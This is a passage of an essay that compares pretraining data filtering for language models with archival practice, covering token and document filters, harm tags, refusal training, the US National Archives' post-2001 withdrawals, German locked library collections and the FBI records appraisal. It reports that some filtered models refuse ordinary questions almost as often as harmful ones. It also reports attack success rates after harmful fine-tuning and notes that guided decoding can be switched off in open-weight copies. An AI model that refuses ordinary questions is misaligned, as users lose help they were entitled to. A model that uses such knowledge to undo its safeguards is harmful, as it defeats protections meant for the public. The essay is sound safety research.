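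2. **Label the obvious tokens.** A token counts as medical if it activates at least two of these features unusually strongly.
3. **Extend the labels.** A token next to a medical one also counts as medical if it activates any of the features at all. Repeating this step labels the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".
4. **Train a cheaper classifier.** Running the autoencoder on a whole corpus would cost too much, so they trained a much smaller model on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It reads the text in both directions, because "virus" means one thing in a medical article and another in a computing one.
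5. **Train the language model.** In one version, called loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

Rathi and Radford compared token and document filters at many thresholds. For the same loss of medical ability, the token filters reduced biology ability less.

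They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that both kinds of filter worked better on larger models. To measure this, they calculated how much computing a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical articles as badly as the filtered model did. For the largest models, it needed less than one seven-thousandth of the filtered model's computing with token removal, and about one-thirtieth with document filtering. These ratios make the differences in ability look larger than they are, because each improvement in prediction takes far more computing than the last. But the largest filtered models did score near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no effect on other subjects.

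How well filtering held up against retraining depended heavily on the type of filter. Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model. Models filtered by token removal needed 13 times as much text as a model that had undergone unlearning, a post-training attempt to erase the subject. Loss masking raised the requirement threefold and document filtering only 1.5-fold, far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different subjects, filters and unlearning methods, so a builder can't assume that either figure will apply to another document filter.

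Builders may be able to make the removal even more durable. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also pushed the model away from medical knowledge at intervals during pretraining. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in labelling errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text and training a larger model, but the model will then be somewhat worse at everything else.

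### Teaching an ignorant model to decline

A model trained without medical text can still generate answers to medical questions. One of Rathi and Radford's models described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", and others produced fluent, false answers that a patient might believe. Developers still need to train such models to decline medical questions.

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal then refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary ones. The model with document filtering, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The success of token removal fits their view that, to refuse correctly, a filtered model only has to detect that a subject is unfamiliar.

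The filtered models had trouble telling medical specialties apart, so builders who remove several subjects would find it hard to teach such a model to decline questions about neurology but discuss infectious disease.

The method might also work less well on weapons than on medicine. Medicine is a broad subject with a distinctive vocabulary, but dangerous science shares words, concepts and causal explanations with harmless science, according to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026). The paper proposes marking hazardous sentences and teaching refusals alongside them, so that the model keeps the knowledge. Rathi and Radford warn that much more capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. They expect filtering to remain useful even then, but only alongside other safeguards.

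Token filtering of the laboratory protocol would require a classifier that recognizes the dangerous steps, because one trained to find virology in general would remove most of the page.

### What laboratories have disclosed

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed company account among these sources. The researchers scored documents for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the high-scoring documents were included. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gets 25%, they describe this as a 33% reduction in accuracy above chance. The effect is modest, and the model knew little to begin with. They don't report how much text the filter removed or whether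 further training would restore the knowledge.

Accuracy on artificial test documents can be a poor guide to choosing a classifier. The most accurate classifier in Chen and colleagues' tests was a large model that followed written instructions. It was too expensive to run on everything, so they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. Adding this check made the filter worse, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered model. Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial documents were too different from real ones.

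OpenAI has disclosed less. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said in the documentation for its open-weight model that it filtered the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could easily do such research but are "incredibly secretive". *Deep Ignorance* lists several developers that had mentioned filtering, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, and reports that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

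Developers of biological models have been more specific. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, and that ESM3-open's training data excludes many viral proteins. These broad rules also exclude viruses that vaccine researchers study.

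By 2026 Anthropic was looking for alternatives to filtering. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a company that wants one model with advanced virology and another without it has to train each separately. The post describes an experimental method, GRAM, that stores dual-use knowledge in a part of the model that developers can delete. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, it worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic hadn't used GRAM in any product and warned that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

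The known losses to legitimate science are small, but the tests are crude. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly lowered scores in chemistry and biology, though neither fell significantly at their chosen threshold. They used multiple-choice questions, and a model could do just as well on those yet be much less help to a virologist reading a difficult paper.

### The US National Archives after 2001

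Archivists have also removed weapons information from collections that were already open. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US National Archives began screening what it called records of concern. Its *Interim Guidance 1600-3* (2002) names four dangers: identity theft, attacks on public sites, misuse of emergency plans and access to information about weapons. In general, staff were to look for "relatively current, accurate, and detailed information" about vital facilities, monuments or personal identity. If they were unsure whether the guidance covered a record, they were to ask a designated liaison. While the Archives was consulting an agency about a record, staff were to keep it available unless it clearly fell into a restricted category.

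The White House set a broader standard for information about weapons of mass destruction. *Action to Safeguard Information Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Card, 2002) directed agencies to protect information that could help someone develop or use such weapons "regardless of its age". The accompanying guidance, *Safeguarding Information Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Kimberly, Huff and Metcalfe), directed agencies to classify such information even if it had never been classified before, unless it had been properly released to the public.

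According to progress reports the Associated Press later obtained, archivists had identified up to 625 million pages that the program might affect and had withdrawn about 1.1 million, or roughly one in 570. They withdrew some whole boxes without much review. They also withdrew a set of naval plans on microfilm because staff had no time to go through it. That set held about 200,000 pages, nearly a fifth of all withdrawn pages. Steve Tilley, who ran the program, said they also "didn't always have the expertise."

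Archivists withdrew Army studies of biological weapons from the 1940s, which may well have been dangerous, but also part of a collection on a Texas river authority that included 114-year-old papers. Officials admitted they had withdrawn many records that should have stayed open. The categories for withdrawal had grown from six to ten by early 2002, and one was material that might be useful to terrorists. A category that vague gives staff almost no guidance, and a builder who told a classifier to remove "anything dangerous" would have the same problem.

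Under the National Archives' *Screening Federal Records for Information Covered by FOIA Exemptions* (2002), staff replaced a withheld item with a card, usually stating the legal reason, and a researcher could ask for another review. When someone requested a record under the Freedom of Information Act, staff had to release any part that the law didn't exempt. Nobody can say whether the screening program prevented an attack, but the builder of a corpus can at least test what knowledge a model has lost.

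### Which objections to removal weaken

The strongest archival objection to removal, that it deprives everyone of the record, is much weaker for scientific papers in a pretraining corpus. Historians lost access to the National Archives' biological weapons studies when it withdrew them, but virologists can still read a filtered paper in its journal and paste it into a prompt if they want the model's help. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a company could give trusted users a database of such papers and keep it from everyone else. That works only if the company controls access to the model, since anyone can give a paper to an open-weight model.

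Removing records from an archive can also damage what remains. After the CIA's repeated reviews of one set of State Department files, the Information Security Oversight Office found that many boxes had lost their original order, and with it some evidence of how the documents were related. Filtering a copy of a crawl, by contrast, leaves the journals and the original crawl unchanged.

Archivists and auditors also object that withdrawing published information achieves little. Applied strictly, this objection would rule out filtering almost anything from the open web. But the purpose of a filter is to keep a model from gathering facts from many papers and explaining them to someone without training, even though the papers stay public. Whether it succeeds depends on how much the model would add to what that person could find and understand alone, which none of these experiments measured.

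Most of the other objections still apply. Experts can read the originals in university libraries, but a nurse at a rural clinic may have only a free chatbot, and would be worse off if a filter removed text about ordinary infectious disease along with the dangerous material. The public also has an interest in knowing what weapons its government developed. A model developer can respect that interest by removing technical steps and keeping the histories, court cases and policy debates, but a blocklist of scientific terms may remove all of this material.

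## Choosing what to do with flagged text

A model developer who wants to exclude working instructions for a weapon but keep its history needs options besides keeping or deleting a whole document. Archivists have long been able to close a file for some years, admit only certain readers, keep a sample, give the material to another institution, or leave a record unchanged and add a note. Most of these options have a counterpart in pretraining.

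| What an archivist can do | Counterpart in a corpus | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the record | Remove the document or passage | The original usually stays on the web |
| Restrict access | Keep a separate corpus, or train a separate model, for approved users | Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it |
| Keep a sample | Keep some of the flagged documents, or give them all less weight | The model reads everything in the sample |
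| Transfer the record | Give a copy to an institution better placed to hold it | The builder can keep a copy too |
| Add a note | Insert a tag or a warning | The model learns the note as part of the text |
| None | Rewrite the text | An archivist who did this would be falsifying the record |

### Germany's locked collections

German research libraries have much experience with restricting access. Librarians there call a locked collection a *Giftschrank*, or poison cabinet. Fülberth (2017) reports in *Indizierung in Bibliotheken heute* that almost every large German library still limits the use of some books because of their contents, mostly neo-Nazi and pornographic works. In Münster, the poison cabinet consists of three locked beechwood cupboards in the reading room.

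German law mostly punishes distributing such books rather than owning them, and it makes exceptions for research, teaching and art. Readers therefore sign a statement that the book is for scholarly use, and most libraries ask for no further proof. Würzburg University Library also requires readers to use a special reading room and generally forbids copying, according to its *Restricted literature* page. Libraries may not, however, hold sexual images of children for any reader.

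The Bavarian State Library in Munich has an unusually detailed system. Moravetz-Kuhlmann (2017), in *Porn, Bombs and Revisionism*, who heads one of its collection departments, describes three levels:

- **Books that a court has banned or prosecutors have seized.** Nobody may borrow them.
- **Books on the federal list of media harmful to minors.** Adults may use them. If the contents are also criminal, such as incitement to hatred, adults may read them only in the reading room and for purposes such as research.
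- **Books that no authority has acted on, but that may break criminal law.** Library staff examine them. If the suspicion holds up, adults may read them in the reading room for the same purposes.

The third level depends on the library's own judgment. Staff keep a list of 112 publishers known for extremist books, but use it only to decide which books to examine more closely. By 2017 the history specialists had listed 1,004 suspect titles and restricted 357 of them. The library had bought 86 books on contemporary history from one publisher of conspiracy theories and restricted six. A corpus builder who blocked that publisher's whole website would also lose the other 80. The library also restricts *Deathtrap!*, a manual on improvised booby traps, which poses much the same problem as the laboratory protocol.

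The city library in Duisburg took a blunter approach in 2015, when it removed every book by Akif Pirinçci, a novelist who had spoken at rallies of the anti-Islam movement Pegida. Other librarians replied that it should at most have excluded the books that attacked the constitution.

The Munich library gets complaints from both directions. A right-wing newspaper compared its procedure to conditions in East Germany, and other people ask just as often why it holds such books at all. This doesn't prove that the library has the balance right, because a bad rule can also draw complaints from both sides. The restriction relies largely on a signature, and neither Fülberth nor Moravetz-Kuhlmann offers evidence that it has stopped anyone from misusing a book. It does make access somewhat harder for casual readers while leaving the books available to historians.

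### Restricting a corpus or a model

A reading room can restrict a book because a librarian hands it to one adult at a time and gets it back. A model's users all share what it learned, so a builder has to separate restricted text before training. The builder can put flagged text in a second corpus and let researchers apply for it, or train a second model on it, perhaps for comment moderators. Pretraining comes closest to a reading room when the builder runs that second model on its own servers, so users never receive a copy of it.

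Some researchers have faced this choice with models trained only on old text. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs* that a modern model can't reason as people did in 1938, because its training data covers the Second World War and it can't set that knowledge aside. Their Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens, with versions whose data ends in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Removing offensive text would defeat the purpose, because the researchers want to study the attitudes of the period.

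According to SourcePulse's project summary, *history-llms*, the models reproduce the racism and misogyny of their sources, and the developers plan to give only researchers access. A second summary, on daily.dev, describes an access framework for sensitive content but also a public release of the training data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model). That release is hard to reconcile with restricted access, since anyone with a checkpoint could run the model without asking permission.

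Other developers of period models have been more open:

- **talkie** has 13 billion parameters and read 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, warn that it can offend users. They released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as Willison (2026) notes in a post on his weblog.
- **TypewriterLM** has 7.24 billion parameters and read 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, released it openly, acknowledged that it may write offensive things, and promised warnings and guardrails in future releases.
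- **Lüshi-1840** writes classical Chinese. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) acknowledges that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank, and recommends it for research on historical language and knowledge cutoffs.

Openness seems defensible for these models. A chatbot that repeats the prejudices of 1913 may insult people, but it gives them little new ability to do harm. Historians also need to inspect it because it can mislead them. Göttlich and colleagues report a workshop participant's warning that such models condense archives that survived unevenly. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus, for example, came from Harvard's library. The case for restricting the laboratory protocol is much stronger, because a single capable user could do serious damage with it.

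### Samples, weights and transfers

Builders who want some abusive text but not all of it can keep a sample or reduce its weight. Training lowers the model's total error,

total = Σ wᵢ × ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on document i and wᵢ is the weight of that document, normally 1. Suppose a filter flags 10 million abusive threads. The builder can keep one thread in twenty at full weight, or keep them all at a weight of 0.05. Either way, the threads have about the same total influence.

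The sample avoids training on 9.5 million threads and leaves 19 in 20 of any exposed addresses out of the corpus. It is also small enough for people to check part of it. The builder can choose whole threads from varied forums, as archivists chose typical counties for the farm loan files. Lower weights keep more variety, which would matter if the rarest kinds of abuse were the most useful. Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment supports keeping some such text but does not favor either method.

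Neither method suits hazardous knowledge. A 5% sample of laboratory protocols could still contain a complete procedure, and a capable model may learn it from very few copies.

Transfer can preserve text that a builder excludes. Moravetz-Kuhlmann describes a well-known historian who gave the Munich library several works from his private collection on Nazism because he wanted them to survive without falling into the wrong hands. A builder could likewise offer a crawled copy of the forum thread to a university that studies extremism, and then exclude the thread without worrying that the forum might close.

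Illegal material needs a quicker response. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) recall in *Common Corpus* that researchers found sexual images of children in LAION, a large image dataset for training. Its maintainers withdrew the dataset and released it again after removing the suspected images. Other people could have downloaded it before it was withdrawn, so builders should check for such material before publishing anything.

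### Notes and the dispute over them

Archivists who hold an offensive record usually keep its wording and explain it in the catalogue. They may also replace an insulting description written by an earlier archivist, while leaving the creator's own title unchanged. Critics worry that the archive will tell readers what to think. The American Library Association has opposed prejudicial labels since 1951 and calls them a censor's tool. In 2021 the US National Archives put a general alert about harmful language at the top of its online catalogue. The alert also appeared above the Declaration of Independence and the Constitution, and critics took it as a verdict on those documents. The Archives answered that the alert referred to the catalogue in general.

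Supporters of notes reply that repeating a slur without comment isn't neutral either, and that a note leaves the record intact. They have the better argument when the note is specific and gives readers a fact they can check, such as "The photographer's title uses a term that was common in 1920 and is now an insult." A general alert says nothing about the particular document, and readers will probably learn to ignore it.

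A human reader can tell a note from the record and skip it, but a model in pretraining learns both as text, and for some purposes the note does damage. Levine and colleagues treat later introductions and footnotes in old books as contamination because they carry knowledge from after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues strip out library stamps and catalogue numbers for the same reason. But a general-purpose model might benefit from the explanations that would spoil a model meant to know only what was known in 1913. If builders store notes separately from the documents and insert them only at training time, the same corpus can serve both kinds of model.

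### Tags, refusals and lessons

*Safety Pretraining* contains the fullest test of alternatives to removal. Pratyush Maini, Sachin Goyal and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on educational web pages and other selected text. They had a language model score a sample of pages from 0 (safe) to 5 against a written standard. Two classifiers that needed less compute then scored the rest, and the researchers used the higher score because they preferred a false alarm to a miss.

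They used the flagged pages in three ways:

- **Rewriting.** For pages that scored 1 to 3, a language model wrote new versions that explained the danger or the history. It used twelve formats, from podcasts to classroom lectures, and produced more than 100 billion tokens.
- **Refusals.** Pages that scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative.
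- **Moral education.** The language model then turned those conversations into articles about why the behaviour is wrong.

After post-training that included refusals, the models complied with few harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, as a customer might, and tested them again. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with.

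| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harm tags and guided decoding | About 8% |

A harm tag is a special token that marks dangerous text. The researchers inserted it at random positions, only in passages that their classifiers had scored as unsafe. The number of tags was 5% of the passage's length, or about 100 in a passage of 2,000 tokens. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% worked best. A model trained this way learns to predict the tag wherever the text becomes dangerous.

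Guided decoding uses that expectation while the model writes. The program keeps several drafts of the answer at once and repeats four steps:

1. Extend each draft with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended draft, compute the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the drafts with the highest probabilities.
4. Keep the few remaining drafts that the model finds most likely.

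The tags had to be in the pretraining text to work well. When the researchers introduced them only in post-training, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%.

The result for the safest pages is the most troubling one for builders who simply delete flagged text. The researchers argue that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text it has never seen, which fits Li and colleagues' findings. But a score of 0 is a strict standard, so the model trained on those pages also missed a great deal of ordinary material. The gap of five percentage points could also partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

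The gains from the added text are large, but their cause is less clear. The refusals closely resemble the behaviour the test measures, so a model could improve through practice without understanding why a request is harmful. Maini and colleagues suggest that the model "begins to internalize principles", but their test can't show this. They also added the ingredients in a fixed order, and moral education might have had a smaller or larger effect if it had come first.

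The researchers tested pretraining tags only together with the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons, so the table doesn't show how well tags would work on original text alone. That is the main gap for anyone who would rather add notes to text than rewrite it. The final figure also depends on guided decoding, which anyone running their own copy of an open-weight model can switch off.

The models did about as well as the raw-text model on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Safety pretraining did not make them refuse more often on 300 harmless requests that sounded dangerous, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in such refusals.

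Tagging changes the effect of a filter's mistakes. If a builder deletes the transgender memoir by mistake, the model never learns from it. Mistakenly tagging the memoir keeps it in the training data but also teaches the model to treat the author's way of speaking as dangerous, and guided decoding then steers answers away from it. Builders should therefore audit tags for errors by group as carefully as they would audit deletions.

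### The postcard rewritten for a child

One of the pages that Maini and colleagues rewrote shows the Duluth postcard. The original page is short. Its title gives the place, and its caption gives the year and describes three Black victims, one lying on the ground and two still hanging. The caption adds that postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs in the United States. The rest is website clutter, such as an invitation to post a comment.

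In the rewritten version, a child has seen an old postcard of "people hanging from trees" and asks what was happening. The parent answers that some people in the country once did very hurtful things to others, and that these were called lynchings. The parent adds that they often had to do with racism and a lack of respect for "people who are different from us".

The published excerpt leaves out the place (Duluth), the year (1920) and the number of victims. It doesn't mention that the victims were Black or that people bought such cards as souvenirs. It also adds trees, which the original page doesn't mention; the mob used a light pole. The phrase "different from us" implies that the family isn't Black. The paper prints only the start of a longer conversation, so some of the missing facts may appear later.

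An archivist would object that this is a new document on the same subject, and no longer evidence of anything that happened in Duluth. The caption records a particular crime, which the conversation replaces with a general lesson. The objection is stronger here because the original wasn't hateful. It reads much like a museum label, and it already included the most important context, the trade in souvenirs.

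The researchers could reasonably reply that they were teaching a model, not keeping an archive, and that the original page is still on the web. They wanted to preserve the facts while making every sentence safe to read on its own, and the rewritten pages lowered the attack success rate. A model may also learn the names and the date from other pages about Duluth. Their version also says plainly that the lynching was wrong, which the original did not.

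The rewrites didn't have to lose the facts. The format may be part of the cause, since a parent talking to a small child has good reasons to be vague, and a classroom lecture might have kept more. One vague page does little harm, but a model trained on 100 billion tokens of such rewriting might learn to discuss atrocities mainly in generalities. General knowledge tests wouldn't reveal this, but a builder could test for it by asking each model who died in Duluth, when, and who killed them.

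Adding a note would meet both aims better. The builder could keep the caption word for word and follow it with two sentences: "In June 1920 a white mob in Duluth, Minnesota, lynched Elias Clayton, Elmer Jackson and Isaac McGhie, three Black circus workers. People bought photographs of their bodies as postcards, which added to the insult." Language models would have to write most such notes and would get some facts wrong, so people should check a sample. If a builder rewrites the text instead, a program can compare the names, dates, places and numbers in the two versions and reject any rewrite that loses too many of them.

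### Old books and newspapers

Historical text makes the choice harder because offensive views are common in it and replacements are scarce. Common Corpus, a collection of about 2 trillion public-domain or openly licensed tokens, includes many 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to handle these texts while discarding little.

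In one study, a toxicity classifier built for the web worked badly on scanned text. It gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters or with ordinary words such as "fear" and "army". Scanning errors make its scores even less reliable. Word lists do no better. In one set of newspapers, for example, "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal.

The researchers had Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model, label 2 million passages in nine languages. It scored each from 0 to 3 on five subjects: race or origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. They used some of these labels to train Celadon, a small classifier that works about 40 times as fast. They then added the five scores together to decide what to do:

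| Total score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | Keep unchanged |
| 3 from a single subject, or 4 to 6 | Keep, with a content warning |
| 7 or more | Rewrite |

The thresholds are deliberately lenient because Arnett and colleagues consider over-correction almost as harmful as under-correction. They may be more lenient than they look, because the total score reflects how many kinds of offence a text contains better than it reflects how bad the worst one is. Two subjects can contribute at most 6 points, so the researchers rewrite a text only if it scores on at least three. An 1890 editorial that openly promotes hatred of one race, and offends in no other way, scores 3 and stays in the corpus unchanged, with a warning. The racist forum thread would probably get a warning too, with at most 3 points for race and 3 for violence.

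A language model writes each warning in the language of the text and explains why the passage may be harmful. The researchers don't tell the model which subject Celadon flagged, so it can disagree with Celadon. If the model finds nothing wrong, they keep that explanation in the corpus too. This makes the warnings more like an archivist's specific notes than a general alert.

The rewriting is much harder to defend. The model is supposed to remove the offence, keep the original style and list its changes. But when a passage contains nothing except a toxic belief, the model rewrites the whole text "in an anti-toxic manner". A racist tract from 1850 could become an argument for equality in the style of 1850 that no one at the time wrote. The corpus would then contain false evidence about the past, rather than the gap left by deleting the tract. A builder who wants an argument for equality from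 that period can find a real one by an abolitionist.

The labels also received little human checking, since the researchers compared the language model's judgment with people's scores on only 15 passages. Celadon's accuracy in matching the language model's labels was between 70% and 75% on each subject, weighted to allow for the rarity of high scores. The researchers did not train a model to see whether the warnings or the rewriting changed its behaviour. Langlais and colleagues later trained two small models on Common Corpus, but tested them only on grammar and common sense.

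### Decisions on the five specimens

The decisions below assume a general English model that should recognize abuse and explain its history without helping anyone make weapons. Some would change if the model had a different purpose. For example, historians training a model to represent 1920 would leave out the modern note on the postcard.

The decisions also depend on the builder first checking how well tags and notes work on small models, because the published experiments haven't tested either one separately from other changes. If tags do nothing, the sampled threads can go in without them. These results are least likely to change the decision on the protocol, since the filtering experiments on hazardous knowledge already support removing it.

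| Document | Disposition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forum thread | Keep a sample of such threads whole, with harm tags; delete the family's address; offer a copy of the original to a research archive | The model needs some examples of abuse, but not all of them, and nobody needs the address |
| Court judgment | Keep it whole and untagged, apart from any address it gives | The judge's reasoning explains the quotations, and a tag would mark that reasoning as dangerous |
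| Postcard caption | Keep it word for word and add a note naming the victims and explaining the souvenir trade | The caption is accurate but incomplete, and rewriting it could lose the facts |
| Memoir | Keep it unchanged, without a tag or warning; remove private details if the friends it names ask | The slurs are affectionate, and a tag would teach the model to avoid the author's way of speaking |
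| Laboratory protocol | Remove the dangerous steps from the general corpus; keep the full text in a restricted corpus for approved laboratories | The steps could help a poisoner, while legitimate researchers can still get them |

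## Recording the reasons and answering for them

Each decision on the five specimens came with a one-sentence reason, which is too little for an outsider to check. Public archives have more practice at explaining such decisions, because the records they allow offices to destroy belong to the public. Two American lawsuits show that an archive's paperwork is of little use if nobody has looked at the records or weighed their value.

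### Disposal schedules

A disposal schedule lists the kinds of records an office holds, with instructions to destroy each kind after a set time or transfer it to the archives. An official of the office signs it and the national archives approves it. Archivists usually explain their reasons in a separate appraisal report. The US National Archives also announces proposed schedules and takes public comments before approving them. A schedule usually covers records that nobody has created yet, so it resembles a filter more than a decision about one box of records.

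The National Archives and Records Administration's *Request for Records Disposition Authority* shows the format. It covers the archivists' papers from a large 1981 review of FBI files. Each numbered item has a title, dates, a volume in feet or inches, a short description and an instruction. For example, the minutes of the meetings where the archivists decided what to keep are marked permanent, and ten volumes listing the files they sampled are marked for immediate destruction.

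Marshall (2006), in *Accounting for Disposition*, compared how the national archives of the United States, Canada and Australia documented appraisal decisions in 2003. She looked at how each archive organized its documentation, how easily the public could get it, and what chance the public had to comment. She argues that society has delegated the choice of which records to keep to archivists, who therefore owe it an account of both their procedure and their reasons for particular decisions. The account should show that they weighed the law, their institution's policies, professional practice and society's values. It also helps later historians understand why an archive contains what it does.

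Marshall based her guidelines on the documents and on interviews with archivists about what would be adequate. That is a sensible way to find out what a good record contains, but it can't show whether good records lead to better decisions.

### Thirty years of approvals at the FBI

In 1979, historians, journalists, political organizations and people the FBI had investigated sued to stop the bureau from destroying its files. In *American Friends Service Committee v. Webster*, Judge Harold Greene (1980) found that for more than thirty years the National Archives had approved the FBI's disposal requests without checking them independently.

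Most of the requests concerned files in the FBI's field offices. The archivists approved them on the theory that headquarters had duplicates, but headquarters mostly had summaries. The surveillance logs, wiretap records and informants' exact words stayed in the field offices. A field office's files on a subject were typically four or five times as bulky as those at headquarters.

Some archivists testified that they could judge the FBI's plans without seeing the documents, which Greene found "wholly incredible". He thought they had probably never asked to see them, because they knew that J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director until 1972, didn't let outsiders see the files. Archivists inspected about 76 files in 1978, but FBI staff had preselected those files.

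Greene also wrote that between 1946 and 1976 no archivist saw a single FBI file in connection with any of the approvals. This may be slightly too strong. According to the National Archives and Records Service's *Appraisal of the Records of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1981), an archivist reviewed 20 sample files in 1945, and the archives approved a request in 1946 after reviewing samples. But the FBI supplied the samples, so reviewing them was no substitute for an independent check.

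A newer schedule, from 1977, gave five criteria for keeping headquarters files, all of which Greene considered too vague. One covered people and groups "deemed to pose a substantial and compelling threat" to defence or foreign policy. The FBI already sorted its files into 191 classes, which the schedule could have used to specify which files to keep. Instead it left the judgment to FBI clerks, who were unlikely to take care to preserve documents that made their employer look bad or supported a claim against it.

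Greene stopped the destruction until the archivists produced a proper plan. The government appealed some of his later orders, arguing that the law gave judges no standard to apply because it told archivists only to keep records with "sufficient administrative, legal, research, or other value". Wald, Ginsburg and Van Pelt (1983) rejected this argument in *American Friends Service Committee, et al. v. William H. Webster* and let the suit continue. They upheld Greene's findings on the field office schedules, but only part of his criticism of the 1977 schedule.

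The FBI case shows that documentation is not enough, since the FBI had schedules and official approvals throughout. A corpus builder could repeat the mistake by recording only what the filter's designers believe about it. For instance, a builder might remove abusive forum threads on the theory that court judgments in the corpus quote the same kind of abuse. This resembles the theory that headquarters had duplicates, and someone should check it by searching the filtered corpus for such judgments.

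### Sampling 25 million files

In February 1981, more than a year after his order, Greene held a hearing because the government had made so little progress. A team of 17 began intensive work in March, and in June he set deadlines that ran to November 9. The team therefore had about eight months in all to appraise some 25 million case files, which took up roughly 300,000 cubic feet. The National Archives and Records Service describes the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it:

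1. **Divide the files.** The FBI filed its cases in 214 classes, such as kidnapping and espionage. The team sampled each class separately, except for a few that it grouped because the FBI investigated and filed them in the same way.
2. **Set the sample sizes.** At headquarters the team planned to take about one file in 2,000. Small classes would then have supplied only one file each, so it took at least 35 from every class with 1,500 or more files, and between 5 and 20 from smaller ones.
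3. **Choose the files by computer.** The team picked a random starting point in each class and then took files at regular intervals. FBI staff saw the list only on the morning the team came for the files.
4. **Watch the files.** Archivists went to the file rooms with FBI staff. If a file was missing, a fixed rule determined which one replaced it. When a review ran overnight, the archivists locked the files in their own cabinets.
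5. **Rate each file.** Reviewers filled in a standard sheet and rated the file's research potential as high, medium, low or none, using written definitions.

The team examined nearly 18,000 files at headquarters and in seven field offices. Only 26.5% had any research potential.

A statistician, Edward Bryant, supplied a table of rules for deciding when a class was safe to destroy. If a share p of a class is valuable, the chance that a random sample of n files contains none of the valuable ones is

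(1 − p)ⁿ

With 35 files and p at 10%, the chance is about 2.5%. Bryant's rule therefore allowed the archivists to destroy a class if they found nothing of value in 35 files, since the risk that more than a tenth of the class was valuable stayed below 5%. (The accompanying text allows one valuable file in the 35, but that would raise the risk to about 12%.)

The rule protects common material much better than rare material. If 1% of a class is valuable, a sample of 35 files has a 70% chance of missing all of it, and in a class of a million files that would mean losing 10,000 valuable ones. A corpus builder who reads 35 pages of a website before blocking it runs the same risk. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of the pages are worth keeping, the builder would have to read about 300 pages and find none worth keeping.

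The archivists knew that samples could miss important cases. They wrote to scholars and historical organizations, compiled a list of about 4,000 exceptional cases to keep regardless of the rules, and set 12 criteria for finding more. A corpus builder could similarly ask historians and community groups for sites that no filter should remove.

The archivists marked about 50,000 cubic feet as permanent, or one-sixth of the total. Within two months of submitting the plan, they found and corrected 20 substantive errors in it. Greene accepted the schedule in September 1986, more than six and a half years after his first order.

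Bradsher (1988), in *The FBI Records Appraisal*, calls the FBI appraisal the most extensive and expensive that federal archivists had carried out. In a review of the archivists' report, F. Gerald Ham (1982), in *Reviews*, puts the cost at more than $500,000 and doubts that many other archives could afford the method. The total was large for one project, but it came to only about two cents for each file the FBI held. Ham praises the sampling but expects arguments over particular choices, such as keeping only the index cards that referred to retained files. He thinks future researchers will ultimately have to judge the appraisal.

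Those researchers will find some of the reasons missing. The data sheets filled 20 feet of shelving, and about 40% of them included a reviewer's comments. The National Archives and Records Administration kept the database made from the sheets, but nobody had entered the comments into it. The sheets are now presumed destroyed, along with the team's general comments on each class, which had helped it decide what to keep, and the signed lists of files the archivists had pulled and replaced. Researchers can still read the minutes and the final report. A builder should keep reviewers' comments with their votes, since text takes up almost no space on a computer.

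### Immigration detention records

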